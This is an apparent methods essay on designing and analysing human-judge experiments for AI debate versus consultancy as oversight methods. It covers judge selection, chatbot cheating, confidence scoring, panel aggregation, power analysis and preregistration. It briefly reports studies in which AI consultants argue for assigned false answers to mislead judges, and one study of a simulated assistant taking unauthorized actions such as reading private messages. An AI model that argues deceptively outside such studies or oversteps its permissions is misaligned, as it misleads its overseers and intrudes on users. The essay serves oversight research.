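The team invited only 51 of the 68 consultancy judges back for the debates, choosing people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. After another round of filtering, 448 debates remained, or 8.8 per person. The consultancy and debate totals are equal, but the filter may have removed different numbers from each. The debate judges had also passed an extra selection based on their behavior as consultancy judges, and they had more practice because debate always came second.

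A rough calculation suggests that selection could explain a good part of debate's lead but is unlikely to explain all of it. If the 17 people who weren't invited back did an average number of consultancies, they account for about 112 of the 448. If they were only guessing, the other 51 must have been right about 63% of the time in consultancies, and debate's lead falls from ten points to about seven. To remove the lead entirely, the 17 would have had to be right only 30% of the time, which is much worse than guessing.

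The team could largely settle the question with its existing data by comparing the two methods among only the 51 judges who did both. The effect of practice would remain, and removing it would require a new experiment that randomizes the order of the methods.

### Judges who know too much

Oversight experiments have an unusual reason to exclude some judges, which is that they already know the answer and so don't reach it through the oversight method being tested.

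Bowman and colleagues removed two people for this reason. Without the model, one scored 84% on the exam questions, against an average of 57% for the other four, and another scored 89% on the reading task, against 49%. The team could not completely rule out cheating, but after talking with the two, it thought one was exceptionally good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

The exclusions are reasonable, but their timing is a problem. All the participants answered 100 questions with the model before answering any without it, so the team chose whom to drop using one of the two scores it was comparing. With everyone included, unaided accuracy would have been about 63% on the exam questions and 57% on the reading task, five and eight points higher than the published figures. The researchers called this a "real but unavoidable selection effect", but they could have avoided it by giving candidates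 a short test on separate questions, with a maximum score for entry, before the experiment began.

Choosing questions whose answers judges can't already know is better still. Michael and colleagues did this with science-fiction stories, and let each person judge only one question per story so that nothing learned in one session could help in another. Khan and colleagues also used each story only once in their human experiments.

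Asking judges for a first answer and dropping everyone who gets it right is a poor way to exclude people who already know the answer. Suppose 100 judges guess between two options and the team drops the 50 who are right, leaving a group with an initial accuracy of zero. If the remaining judges have a useless conversation with an AI and guess again, about half will be right, and the conversation will seem to have raised accuracy by about 50 percentage points. This would happen with every method, so the methods could still be compared, but the gains would be meaningless. A team that must use first answers can instead drop anyone who is very confident, whether right or wrong.

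### Judges hired for skill

Some teams want good judges, since a company that relied on human supervision would presumably hire and train them. In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues received 144 applications on Upwork and hired 32 people, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. They then kept the 16 who were most accurate in the pilot after looking at the story. This may have favoured people who were good at finding answers for themselves and so had least to gain from arguments. If so, the study's null result is weaker evidence about less skilled judges.

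Choosing judges by accuracy also requires an answer key, which real supervisors won't have for the questions that matter most. Khan and colleagues deliberately avoided this and cut their pool from 30 to 21 based on how much judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. But judges who fall for the same misleading argument also agree with one another.

Judges differ so much in skill that a change in the mix of judges can look like a difference between methods. The study by Michael and colleagues had 19 participants, including 12 members of a university debating team and six researchers on the project. The best two judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and the top half were right at least 90% of the time. The researchers also knew what the experiment was testing, which could have affected how hard they tried under each method. Randomly assigning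 each judge some debates and some consultancies, in a random order, would deal with differences in skill but not with the researchers' knowledge of what was being tested.

### Judges who ask a chatbot

An online participant can paste a question into a chatbot and copy the reply. This is worse for an oversight experiment than for most studies, because the participant then has a second AI adviser that the researchers don't know about.

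Suppose that judges are right 55% of the time alone and 70% after a debate, and that a chatbot would be right 90% of the time. If 30% of judges in both groups secretly use the chatbot, the measured gain from debate shrinks from 15 points to 10.5. But judges working alone have more reason to cheat. If 30% of them use the chatbot and none of the debate judges do, the measured gain is only 4.5 points.

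Carro and colleagues told participants not to consult the internet, chatbots or books. They don't estimate how many did so anyway, but their data suggest that few used a chatbot before giving their first answers. Those answers were right about 48% of the time, while the five commercial language models that the team asked without special instructions were right 84% to 93% of the time. If many participants had used a chatbot, their first answers should have been much better. This is weaker evidence about final answers, because the debate might have made people curious enough to consult a chatbot afterward.

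Using obscure fiction does not reliably stop judges from looking up answers. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably trained on the public-domain stories they used, so a judge with a chatbot might have been able to learn the plots from it. They knew their judges, who were university employees, so cheating was less likely than it would be among anonymous workers.

Selecting judges who write good explanations, as Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues did, was once a good way to find people who took the task seriously. But a chatbot can now write a thoughtful paragraph in seconds, so this filter may favour people who use one over people who do the work themselves.

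Researchers can make cheating harder by blocking copying and pasting, recording when judges leave the page, or inviting them to work under supervision. They can also include a few questions that popular chatbots get wrong in a distinctive way and see which judges give the same answer. If researchers ask judges afterwards whether they used AI, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay, some should admit it, though the count will probably be too low.

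Excluding judges who admit to using a chatbot or get caught creates the same problem as the speed limit. If unaided judges use chatbots more often than debate judges, the rule removes more of them, and those who remain may be more knowledgeable or more honest than the debate judges. The main analysis should include everyone, with a second version that leaves out suspected chatbot users. If the results differ, the experiment can't reliably separate the method's effect from the chatbot's, and the team needs to run it again under closer supervision.

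## Using and combining judges' stated confidence

In most oversight experiments, judges give a number with each answer to show how sure they are. Researchers use these numbers to measure calibration, set aside low-confidence answers and combine several judges' answers into one verdict. Each use involves choices that can change a study's conclusion, even after the researchers have decided which judges' answers to include.

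### Asking for a probability or a rating

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked judges for a probability, which they gave by dragging a slider that divided 100% between answers A and B. The researchers instructed judges without even a hunch to choose 50% for each. Judges in the first experiment had practised with a similar tool, using examples such as a bag of eight "A" balls and two "B" balls.

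Rahman and colleagues asked judges to choose an answer and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Carro and colleagues did the same, with 0 meaning "not at all confident" and 100 meaning "extremely confident".

These scales are not interchangeable. With two options, a probability below 50% for the chosen answer makes no sense, because it implies that the judge thinks the other answer is more likely. On a rating scale, a judge who is guessing would naturally give a low number.

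The COVID-19 study shows that judges used ratings in this second way. From the rates that Rahman and colleagues published, a reader can work out how often judges' first answers were right at each level of confidence:

| Rating of the first answer | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 115 | 53% |
| 40–70 | 317 | 56% |
| 70–100 | 464 | 69% |

If the ratings were probabilities, judges should have got fewer than 40% of the answers in the lowest group right. They got about half right, as they would by guessing. High ratings are informative, but the 69% accuracy for them is far below what most of those ratings would imply if read as probabilities.

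A team can convert ratings to probabilities by treating 0 as a pure guess, so that the probability is 50% plus half the rating. This changes the scores a great deal. The judge who first called the antibody claim false gave a rating of 61, which is a 61% probability on the wrong answer if taken at face value and about 80% after the conversion. Judges probably differ in what they mean by 61, so neither reading will suit all of them.

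A rating is still useful for sorting answers. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues collected both a probability and a five-point rating that ran from "I'm just guessing" to "I'm certain". Before they had any help, judges were right on 55% of all questions and on 60% of those where they said they were doing more than guessing. A team that plans to use log-odds or Brier scores should ask for probabilities, though, because both are calculated from probabilities.

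### Two versions of the Brier score

Researchers calculate the Brier score, the squared distance between stated probabilities and the truth, in two ways. Let *p* be the probability that a judge puts on the correct answer. The one-answer version counts only that probability:

score = (1 − *p*)²

The two-answer version adds the squared error on the wrong answer, which is the same size when there are only two options:

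score = (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)² = 2(1 − *p*)²

The team then averages over all judgments. The one-answer version runs from 0 to 1 and the two-answer version from 0 to 2. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25 on the first and 0.5 on the second. A published score of 0.3 is therefore worse than that judge's score on the one-answer scale but much better on the two-answer scale.

The accuracy figures in a paper usually indicate which version the team used. A judge who is completely certain every time has a one-answer score equal to their share of wrong answers, which makes a convenient yardstick:

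| Group | Accuracy | Published score | One-answer score if always certain | Likely version | Published score on the one-answer scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 70% | 0.231 | 0.30 | One-answer | 0.23 |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 60% | 0.335 | 0.40 | One-answer | 0.34 |
| Recchia and colleagues, no arguments | 69% | 0.329 | 0.31 | Two-answer | 0.16 |
| Recchia and colleagues, both arguments | 73% | 0.376 | 0.27 | Two-answer | 0.19 |

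The judges' scores in the study by Recchia and colleagues are far more likely to be on the two-answer scale than the one-answer scale. On the one-answer scale, the judges would have scored worse than people who claimed complete certainty every time, which could happen only if they were nearly certain when wrong and hesitant when right. Instead, they moved towards the model's answer more strongly when it was right.

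Rahman and colleagues' scores, by contrast, fit the one-answer scale better. If they were on the two-answer scale, the consultancy judges would have a one-answer score of 0.17 with an accuracy of only 60%. To score that well, they would have needed an excellent sense of which of their own answers were wrong. But the judges were overconfident under both methods, especially when their confidence was above 80.

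Debate in the COVID-19 study has the best of the four published scores, but after the conversion both groups from the other study do better. Comparing the published scores directly therefore gives the wrong order. The two studies used different questions and different confidence scales, so the converted scores don't show that one form of supervision is better than another. The conversion also shows that the consultancy judges did worse than 0.25, the score they would have got by answering 50 every time.

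Unlike average log-odds, the Brier score doesn't reward exaggeration. A judge who thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right can expect a score of 0.24 on that answer by saying so, and a worse score of 0.39 by claiming 99%.

A better Brier score does not always mean better calibration, because accuracy also affects the score. If every judge in the COVID-19 study had put 80% on whichever answer they chose, debate would still have scored 0.06 better than consultancy because more of its judges were right. The actual gap was 0.10, so accuracy may account for more than half of it. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the Brier score differed between the two groups, but the other calibration measures, which their plan listed as exploratory, did not. To measure calibration itself, a team can compare judges' average stated probability with their accuracy.

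### The cost of a confident mistake

The clamp determines how far a confident mistake can lower the log-odds of the correct answer. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence puts the correct answer at log-odds of −4.6, and one given with 99.9% confidence puts it at −6.9.

Suppose a judge answers ten questions, putting 75% on the right answer nine times and 100% on the wrong answer once. The judge's average log-odds on the right answer are 0.53 if confidence is clamped at 99% and 0.30 if it is clamped at 99.9%. Because of the one wrong answer, changing the clamp nearly halves the score.

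The same thing can happen to a comparison between groups. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, which clamped confidence at 1% and 99%, the groups differed by 0.16 in final log-odds. Each judge answered 48 questions, so moving the clamp to 0.1% and 99.9% would lower a judge's average by about 0.05 for every wrong answer given with full certainty and raise it by the same amount for every right one. Three or four more of these wrong answers per judge in one group would be enough to produce a gap as large as the observed difference.

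The Brier score hardly changes, since a wrong answer scores 0.980 at 99% confidence and 0.998 at 99.9%. A team that prefers log-odds can choose a clamp to suit its slider. If the slider moves in whole percentages, a clamp at 99% treats 99% and 100% as the same answer, while one at 99.5% keeps them distinct without greatly increasing the penalty for being certain and wrong.

### Several verdicts from one panel

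A supervisor may want a verdict from several judges. Suppose three judges read the same debate and put 45%, 45% and 95% on the correct answer. Whether the panel accepts that answer depends on the rule for combining them:

| Rule | Calculation | Panel's verdict on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Two of three judges are below 50% | Rejects |
| Median probability | 45% | Rejects |
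| Mean probability | (45 + 45 + 95) ÷ 3 = 62% | Accepts |
| Mean log-odds | (−0.20 − 0.20 + 2.94) ÷ 3 = 0.85, or 70% | Accepts |
| Sum of log-odds | 2.54, or 93% | Accepts |
| Vote weighted by probability | 55 + 55 = 110 against 95 | Rejects |
| Vote weighted by a 0–100 rating | 10 + 10 = 20 against 90 | Accepts |

Summing the judges' log-odds would be correct if each judge had independent evidence, but they have all read the same debate, so 93% is much too confident.

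The last two rows both use confidence-weighted voting, in which each judge's vote counts in proportion to their confidence in the answer they chose. The judges' beliefs are the same in both rows, but one team asked for probabilities and the other asked for ratings on which 0 means a guess. That difference alone can reverse a panel's verdict.

Averaging gives a single confident judge a lot of influence, and that judge may be wrong. If the three judges had instead put 55%, 55% and 5% on the correct answer, a majority vote would accept that answer, while the mean (38%) and the mean log-odds (30%) would reject it. Which rule is better depends on whether the most confident judges are usually right.

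The choice of clamp can also change the panel's decision. Suppose four judges put 20% on an answer and a fifth puts 100% on it. With a clamp at 99%, averaging their log-odds gives 45%, so the panel rejects the answer. With a clamp at 99.9%, it gives 57%, so the panel accepts it.

### Combining judges after an experiment

Carro and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence so far on combining human judges in debate experiments. Each of their 507 judges saw a single session about one of ten developments, such as supersonic aircraft or nuclear fusion. The team first identified judges' general beliefs by having them choose between two statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Judges then chose between two specific statements, such as the true one that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the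 false one that it had only funded exploratory research and then lost interest.

Claude Opus 4.5 played either both debaters or the single consultant. The debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. After the debate or consultancy, judges chose between the specific statements again. In one condition, the final question was about a related claim that the debaters had not discussed. In two others, judges answered on their own and then discussed their answer, either with other people or with two language models that argued for opposite sides.

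| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after the AI session | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two language models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

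The team's main result is the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, which was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Nineteen judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Consultancy had no significant effect.

The starting accuracy of 41.3% was below the 50% expected from people guessing between two answers. Judges with a wrong general belief began with only 20% of their specific answers right, since the team had written the false statements to fit that belief. In the other four conditions, judges with a wrong general belief began at about 33%, and overall starting accuracy was close to 50%. Chance may explain part of the low start, because a group of 92 people who were guessing would land at least that far from 50% about one time in ten.

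If so, part of the gain would have happened anyway, as the luck evened out. More than half of the 16-point rise only brought judges up to chance, and their final accuracy of 57.6% is not significantly better than chance (p is about 0.14). A control group that answered twice with nothing in between would show how much accuracy rises without any intervention.

The paper's data allow a better estimate. Judges in both discussion conditions also read a debate and answered alone before they talked to anyone, so up to that point they received the same treatment as the 92 debate judges. Across all 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain is ten points instead of 16, but the evidence for it is stronger, with 58 switches to the right answer and 25 away from it (p < 0.001 before any correction). A plan that defined "debate" as every session in which judges had read a debate but not yet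 discussed it would have made this the main result.

The comparison with consultancy is less clear. Debate's gain exceeds consultancy's by 19 points among the 92 judges (p is about 0.03, uncorrected) and by 13 points among all 324 (p is about 0.10). On final accuracy alone, the p-values are about 0.25 and 0.11. The result for the related question is also uncertain. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate's benefit carries over, because accuracy was almost the same as on the original question. But the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between the two questions runs from 15 points one way to 13 the other, and the final accuracy of 58.4% is not significantly above chance.

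The team's power analysis calculated that 200 people, or 20 in each of ten groups, would give 80% power to detect a medium-sized interaction between the method and judges' general beliefs. The published results for human judges instead rely on before-and-after tests within each condition and comparisons between pairs of conditions, which the power analysis did not cover. With 80 consultancy judges and 92 debate judges, a true ten-point difference in final accuracy would reach significance only about a quarter of the time.

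### Voting with borrowed judges

Voting and weighted voting were not separate experimental conditions. Carro and colleagues took judges who had read the same debate in the three conditions with individual answers, put them into groups of three, and calculated what each group would have decided. They state plainly that they reanalysed existing data for this. Both methods used the same 72 groups, as an appendix confirms:

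| Rule | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) | 14 groups |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) | 14 groups |

The abstract highlights weighted voting as the most accurate of the methods that use several human judges. Its final lead over a simple majority was two groups, the same as before anyone read a debate. Weighting votes by confidence therefore added nothing to the gain from debate, and a two-group difference could easily be chance.

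The larger gains from voting are partly a mathematical effect. If three judges decide independently and each is right 58.6% of the time, the majority is right about 63% of the time, almost exactly what these groups achieved. When each judge is right less than half the time, a majority vote makes the group less accurate than its members, so voting exaggerates any change that crosses 50%. The 216 group members gained 13 points individually, while the groups gained 19.

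Grouping the same people differently could have produced different totals, and the paper does not explain how the researchers chose group members when more than three judges had read a debate. Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging the results of every possible group of three, but they can't treat those groups as independent because the groups share members.

Discussion did not improve on voting. After people talked to one another, their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy stayed about the same. In the condition with two language models, confidence rose from 71 to 76, and accuracy rose by three points, which was not significant. Because discussion can make people surer without making them more accurate, a team that weights votes by confidence has to decide whether to use the ratings from before or after a discussion.

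Confidence can also be misleading. In similar experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate had mixed effects on LLM judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not significant. When the team told LLM judges on a panel to hold a false general belief, the judges were usually less confident in their correct answers than in their mistakes. A randomly chosen correct answer from these judges had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one only 10% to 37% of the time. Weighting their votes by confidence would therefore favour the mistakes.

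### Thresholds for confident answers

Instead of combining judges, a supervisor could accept confident answers and send the rest for further checking. Carro and colleagues tested this on human judges who had read debates:

| Minimum rating | Accuracy of the answers kept |
|---|---|
| None | 61.3% |
| 75 | 74.0% |
| 85 | 75.0% |

At a confidence threshold of 85, the supervisor keeps only 27.6% of the answers, or about 60 judgments. Their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from the low 60s to the mid-80s. The answers below the threshold are right about 56% of the time, so the supervisor still has to check most answers.

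The pattern is still encouraging because accuracy rose with the confidence threshold, but the team reported it only for debate. After consultancy, judges' average confidence rose by 16 points, more than after debate, while their accuracy fell slightly. We would need accuracy at the same thresholds for both methods to know whether debate makes high confidence more trustworthy.

The team also asked whether less confident judges benefit more from debate. It split judges by their first rating in three ways, at the median, at 50 and at 70. The less confident group gained about four to five points more each time, but none of the differences was significant (all p > 0.15). Because the three splits overlap and use the same people, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The team nonetheless headed the result with the claim that less confident judges benefit more,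 though it acknowledged in the text that the evidence is inconclusive.

Rahman and colleagues used cutoffs of 40 and 70 to form three groups. In the lowest group, debate led consultancy by 20 points in final accuracy, a larger lead than in the other two. But that group contains only 60 debates and 55 consultancies, and the lead might shrink or grow with a cutoff of 50. A team with no reason to prefer a particular cutoff can use the rating itself in a regression or publish the accuracy at every threshold.

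### Settling the rules in advance

Six choices about confidence need to be in the plan, because each can alter the result after the answers are in:

| Choice | A commitment that leaves no room for a second version |
|---|---|
| Elicitation format | Judges divide 100% between the two answers, with 50% meaning no idea |
| Score | The one-answer Brier score, with the formula written out |
| Clamp | For log-odds, probabilities below 0.5% or above 99.5% move to those limits |
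| Combining rule | The mean of three judges' probabilities, given before any discussion, averaged over every possible group of three who saw the same debate |
| Thresholds | One cutoff, such as 80%, which the team applies to every method and reports with the share of answers it keeps |
| Ties | A panel at exactly 50% counts as half right |

Ties are easy to overlook with an odd number of judges because a majority vote can't produce one, but a weighted vote can, for example when one judge with a rating of 80 disagrees with two who each chose 40. People like round numbers, so ties will be more common than with precise probabilities. For panels of LLM judges, Carro and colleagues broke ties in weighted votes by simple majority and counted groups that failed to reach a required consensus as wrong. They state no such rule for their human panels, where the methods' results differ by two groups.

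## Writing a plan for a debate experiment

Suppose a team wants to know whether people judge answers better after reading a debate between two AI systems than after reading arguments from a single AI consultant. The team commissions 120 short stories and keeps them unpublished, so judges can't look them up and chatbots can't have trained on them. Each story has one question with two possible answers. The AI systems can read the story, while judges see only the arguments and any passages they quote. The team could file the following plan.

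### The plan

1. Data so far. We ran a pilot with 20 judges and ten other stories. We tried six versions of the debate prompt and four of the consultancy prompt, and kept the ones that misquoted the stories least often. We have not yet generated any transcripts or recruited any judges for the main study.
2. Hypothesis. Judges who read debates will choose the right answer more often than judges who read consultancies.
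3. Comparison. In a debate, two copies of one model defend opposite answers for three rounds, with up to 150 words each per round. In a consultancy, one copy defends an assigned answer for three rounds, with up to 300 words per round. The consultant defends the right answer in half of each judge's sessions. Judges can't ask questions. We tell all judges how we assign the sides.
4. Judges. We will recruit adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific and admit those who pass a reading test, in blocks of 20. In each block, a computer randomly assigns ten judges to debate and ten to consultancy. Each judge answers ten questions, so a block covers all 100 questions once with each method.
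5. Primary outcome. Judges divide 100% between the two answers. Putting more than 50% on the right answer scores 1, exactly 50% scores ½, and less scores 0.
6. Main test. A linear mixed model will predict the score from the method. It gives each judge and each question their own level, and lets the effect of the method vary between questions. The test is two-sided with a 5% threshold. We will report the difference in percentage points with a 95% confidence interval.
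7. Fallback. If the software finds no stable solution or warns that the model is too complicated, we will remove the correlation between a question's level and its method effect. If that also fails, we will use ordinary regression with standard errors clustered by judge and by question. We will report the first version that works.
8. Exclusions. We will exclude nobody after assignment. Unfinished sessions score ½. A secondary analysis will leave out judges who tell us they used a chatbot.
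9. Sample size and stopping. We will assign 200 judges, 100 to each method, and give each a week to finish. Nobody will compare the two methods' accuracy before the last judge's week ends. If we run out of money, we will stop at the end of a complete block.
10. AI components. An attached file contains the model's exact version, all prompts word for word, the sampling settings, the 100 questions and 20 reserve questions in a fixed order. For each question we will generate two debates, with the side defending the right answer opening one of them, and two consultancies, one for each answer. If the model refuses to argue, we will try twice more with the same prompt and then replace the question with the next reserve for both methods. We will post a hash of the 400 transcripts before recruiting anyone.
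11. Loss of the model. If the provider withdraws the model before we have all 400 transcripts, we will discard them and generate a full set with the backup model named in the file.
12. Interpretation. If the whole confidence interval is above zero, the result supports the hypothesis. If it isn't, and its upper end is below ten points, the result counts against the hypothesis. If the interval includes both zero and ten, the result is inconclusive.
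13. Other analyses. The one secondary test compares Brier scores. Everything else is exploratory.

### How many judges

The sample size starts from the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which judges were right after 70% of debates and 60% of consultancies. If every judgment were independent, the standard formula would be:

judgments per method = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

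*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% threshold, and 0.84 from 80% power. The answer is 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 353. Another common version of the formula gives 356, so 355 is a reasonable target.

The formula squares the gap between the methods, so small gaps take many more judgments to detect. If debate led by only five points (65% against 60%), the team would need about 1,470 judgments per method. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi et al., 2026) recommends planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice and treating published effects as upper bounds, because journals tend to publish overestimates. The ten-point gap from the COVID-19 study may well be an overestimate too. The team can still plan for ten points if it has decided that a smaller gain wouldn't make debate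 worth using.

Judgments by one person are not independent, since a careful reader does well on most questions. The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are. A correlation of 0.1 means roughly that judges' long-run accuracy varies around 65% with a standard deviation of 15 points. The formula's answer then has to be multiplied by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (judgments per judge − 1) × correlation

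| Judgments per judge | Correlation | Design effect | Judgments per method | Judges per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 515 | 52 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 675 | 68 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 994 | 100 |
| 48 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 2,024 | 43 |

The last row uses the number of questions each judge answered in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues. With that many questions, the team would pay for three times as many judgments as with ten questions per judge, but would need only 25 fewer judges. At this correlation, the team needs at least about 36 judges per method, however many questions each person answers.

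The plan gives each judge only one method. Someone who has watched two debaters expose each other's mistakes may become more suspicious of a lone consultant, which would make consultancy look better than it is. Letting every judge use both methods would require fewer judges, because each person's skill would affect both scores.

### Why questions add uncertainty

Sixty-eight judges per method would be enough if debate helped equally on every question. But it probably helps a lot when the story contains one decisive sentence and hardly at all when the answer depends on tone. If a sample of 20 questions happens to include many of the first kind, it will overstate the average benefit of debate, and recruiting more judges won't correct that.

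Suppose debate's advantage averages ten points but varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15. The question set then contributes its own error to the result, equal to 15 divided by the square root of the number of questions. The following figures are approximate:

| Questions | Power with 68 judges per method | Highest possible power, with unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 56% |
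| 20 | 54% | 85% |
| 40 | 65% | 99% |
| 100 | 74% | Nearly 100% |

Carro and colleagues asked about only ten scientific developments, so even with a very large number of judges, their experiment might not have shown whether debate helps on scientific claims in general. Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims, which is a much better basis for generalizing.

Brain-imaging researchers have also ignored variation between the pictures and words they show people. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, standardized effects often shrank by half or more after the analysis allowed for this variation. In language research, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warns that treating all raters as identical makes studies look more powerful than they are. Many common designs, such as three raters for each of 100 items, are too small to detect modest differences.

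The plan therefore uses 100 questions and raises the number of judges to 100 per method, which gives about 86% power. If the correlation within a judge were 0.2, power would fall to about 74%.

### Simulating the experiment first

Formulas can't easily handle everything in the plan. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, explain that the available formula for a sample of people answering a sample of questions covers only a single comparison between two conditions. The debate study fits that description, but it also has half marks, unfinished sessions and a fallback model. A simulation can include all three:

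1. Invent 200 judges and 100 questions, drawing each judge's skill, each question's difficulty and debate's advantage on each question from assumed distributions.
2. Generate 2,000 answers, with a few sessions unfinished, and run the planned analysis on them, including the fallback if needed.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count the share of runs with a significant result. That share is the power.

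With 1,000 runs, the estimate is accurate to within about 2.5 points, and with 200 runs, to within about 5.5. The team should vary its assumptions, since the correlation and the variation between questions are guesses until someone measures them.

Before that, it should set debate's advantage to zero. About 5% of the runs should then be significant, and a much higher share means the planned analysis produces too many false positives. *A power analysis framework*, a guide to experiments on mosquito control, includes a design with only two test chambers per treatment, for which this check returned 15% instead of 5%. Discovering this in a simulation takes an afternoon, and the team can still change the analysis.

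Simulation also shows how much the exclusion rule reduces power. If one session in 20 goes unfinished and scores ½, a true ten-point gap shrinks to 9.5 points and power falls from 86% to about 82%. That loss is reasonable because the rule keeps every judge in the analysis.

### A fallback order for the statistics

Some of the mixed models that Recchia and colleagues had planned failed to reach a stable solution. If the plan doesn't list fallback models in order, a team in that position can choose among several simpler models after seeing which one favours its hypothesis.

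Simplifying a model can also change its error rate. If the team stopped letting debate's effect vary between questions, the model would usually run, but its p-values would tend to be too small, as probably happened with the mixed model in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues. However, keeping variation that the data can barely detect can reduce power. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) examined this trade-off by simulating data with known amounts of variation and fitting five models that differed only in how much of it they allowed for.

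The plan therefore drops the least important part first, the correlation between how hard a question is and how much debate helps on it. The second fallback is ordinary regression, which always produces a result. Its clustered standard errors allow for similarities between answers from the same judge and between answers to the same question. They can be unreliable with few judges or questions, but 200 judges and 100 questions should be enough.

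### Looking at the results early

A team that tests its results halfway and again at the end, each time at the 5% threshold, has an 8.3% chance of a false positive. The plan avoids this by forbidding any comparison of the two methods until data collection ends. The team can still count finished sessions and fix broken web pages.

A team that wants the option of stopping early can plan an interim test. For example, it could test after 100 judges with a threshold of 0.005 and again after 200 with a threshold of 0.048, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. It would stop early only if the difference were very large, and it would lose almost no power. The plan has to state both thresholds and exactly when the first test will happen.

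A team also needs a rule for uneven groups. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which people supervised a simulated AI assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action, another decided only on the actions that an AI reviewer passed to them, and a third wrote standing rules in advance.

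After the first 100 submissions and the preregistered exclusions, the groups had 34, 44 and 16 people. Yan then recruited more people for the rules group alone, which raised it from 16 to 35 and the total to 113. These later participants were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the others. Recruiting extra people for one group can also give a team a second chance to get a significant result.

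Yan checked the result using only the initial sample. There, people with standing rules blocked 25 percentage points fewer of the unauthorized actions than people who decided every case, compared with 20 points fewer in the full sample, so the late recruitment didn't create the main finding. Assigning people in blocks, as the debate plan does, would probably have kept the groups even from the start.

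### Freezing the AI

Judges in a debate experiment respond to text that an AI wrote, so a change in the AI changes the experiment. Providers sometimes alter a model without changing its name. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recommends recording the exact model version, the date of access, every prompt word for word, the sampling settings and the limits on length and retries. For a model with downloadable weights, researchers should record the hash of the weights and any compression applied to them.

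Vaccaro tested how much such choices matter by checking whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the correct answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. Across the 2,430 combinations, the effect ranged from the reverse of anchoring to stronger anchoring than people usually show, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing which combinations to publish.

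A debate team has a similar choice of prompts, and it can test them cheaply on an LLM judge before paying people. It might then unintentionally keep a debate prompt that works unusually well and a consultancy prompt that works unusually badly, so the team records in the plan how many versions it tried and how it chose between them.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a stronger safeguard in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Researchers develop their method on current models, preregister it, and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. Because that model didn't exist when they preregistered, they can't have tuned their prompts to it.

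To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues asked models to estimate how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The right answer was presumably none, since public chatbots came later. In 74% of cases, a prompt or setting that produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next. The figure was 73% in a second task, which compared food diaries. In their own preregistered test, six of seven misleading configurations no longer produced a false result on the new model.

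This approach has drawbacks for a debate experiment. The next model may refuse to defend false answers, or it may be so much stronger that the pilot is no longer a good guide. The team would also have to define which models are eligible and when to abandon one. Thomas and colleagues suggest criteria such as price, a minimum benchmark score and a maximum rate of unusable answers. The debate plan uses an existing model because the team needs to know beforehand that the model will argue both sides. Readers therefore have to trust the team's account of how it chose the prompts.

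The plan also freezes the transcripts so that every judge assigned to a debate reads the same words. Yan similarly had a model review all 18 actions the day before recruitment began, then showed everyone in that group the same decisions. Once the transcripts exist, the provider can retire the model without affecting the study.

Freezing has a drawback, which is that judges can't ask questions. Questioning may be an important part of how debate works, so a team may prefer live sessions. If the provider retires the model halfway through such a study, the team should not simply switch to another one and continue, because the combined result would describe a mixture of two experiments. It could instead follow this rule:

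- If at least seven of the ten blocks are complete, stop there and analyse them. Power would be about 75%, and the retirement has nothing to do with the results, so stopping early doesn't bias them.
- If fewer are complete, start again with the backup model and report the abandoned sessions separately.

Archiving is useful with either design because the model's outputs may be impossible to generate again. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to keep the prompts exactly as sent, the raw outputs, and the time of each request.

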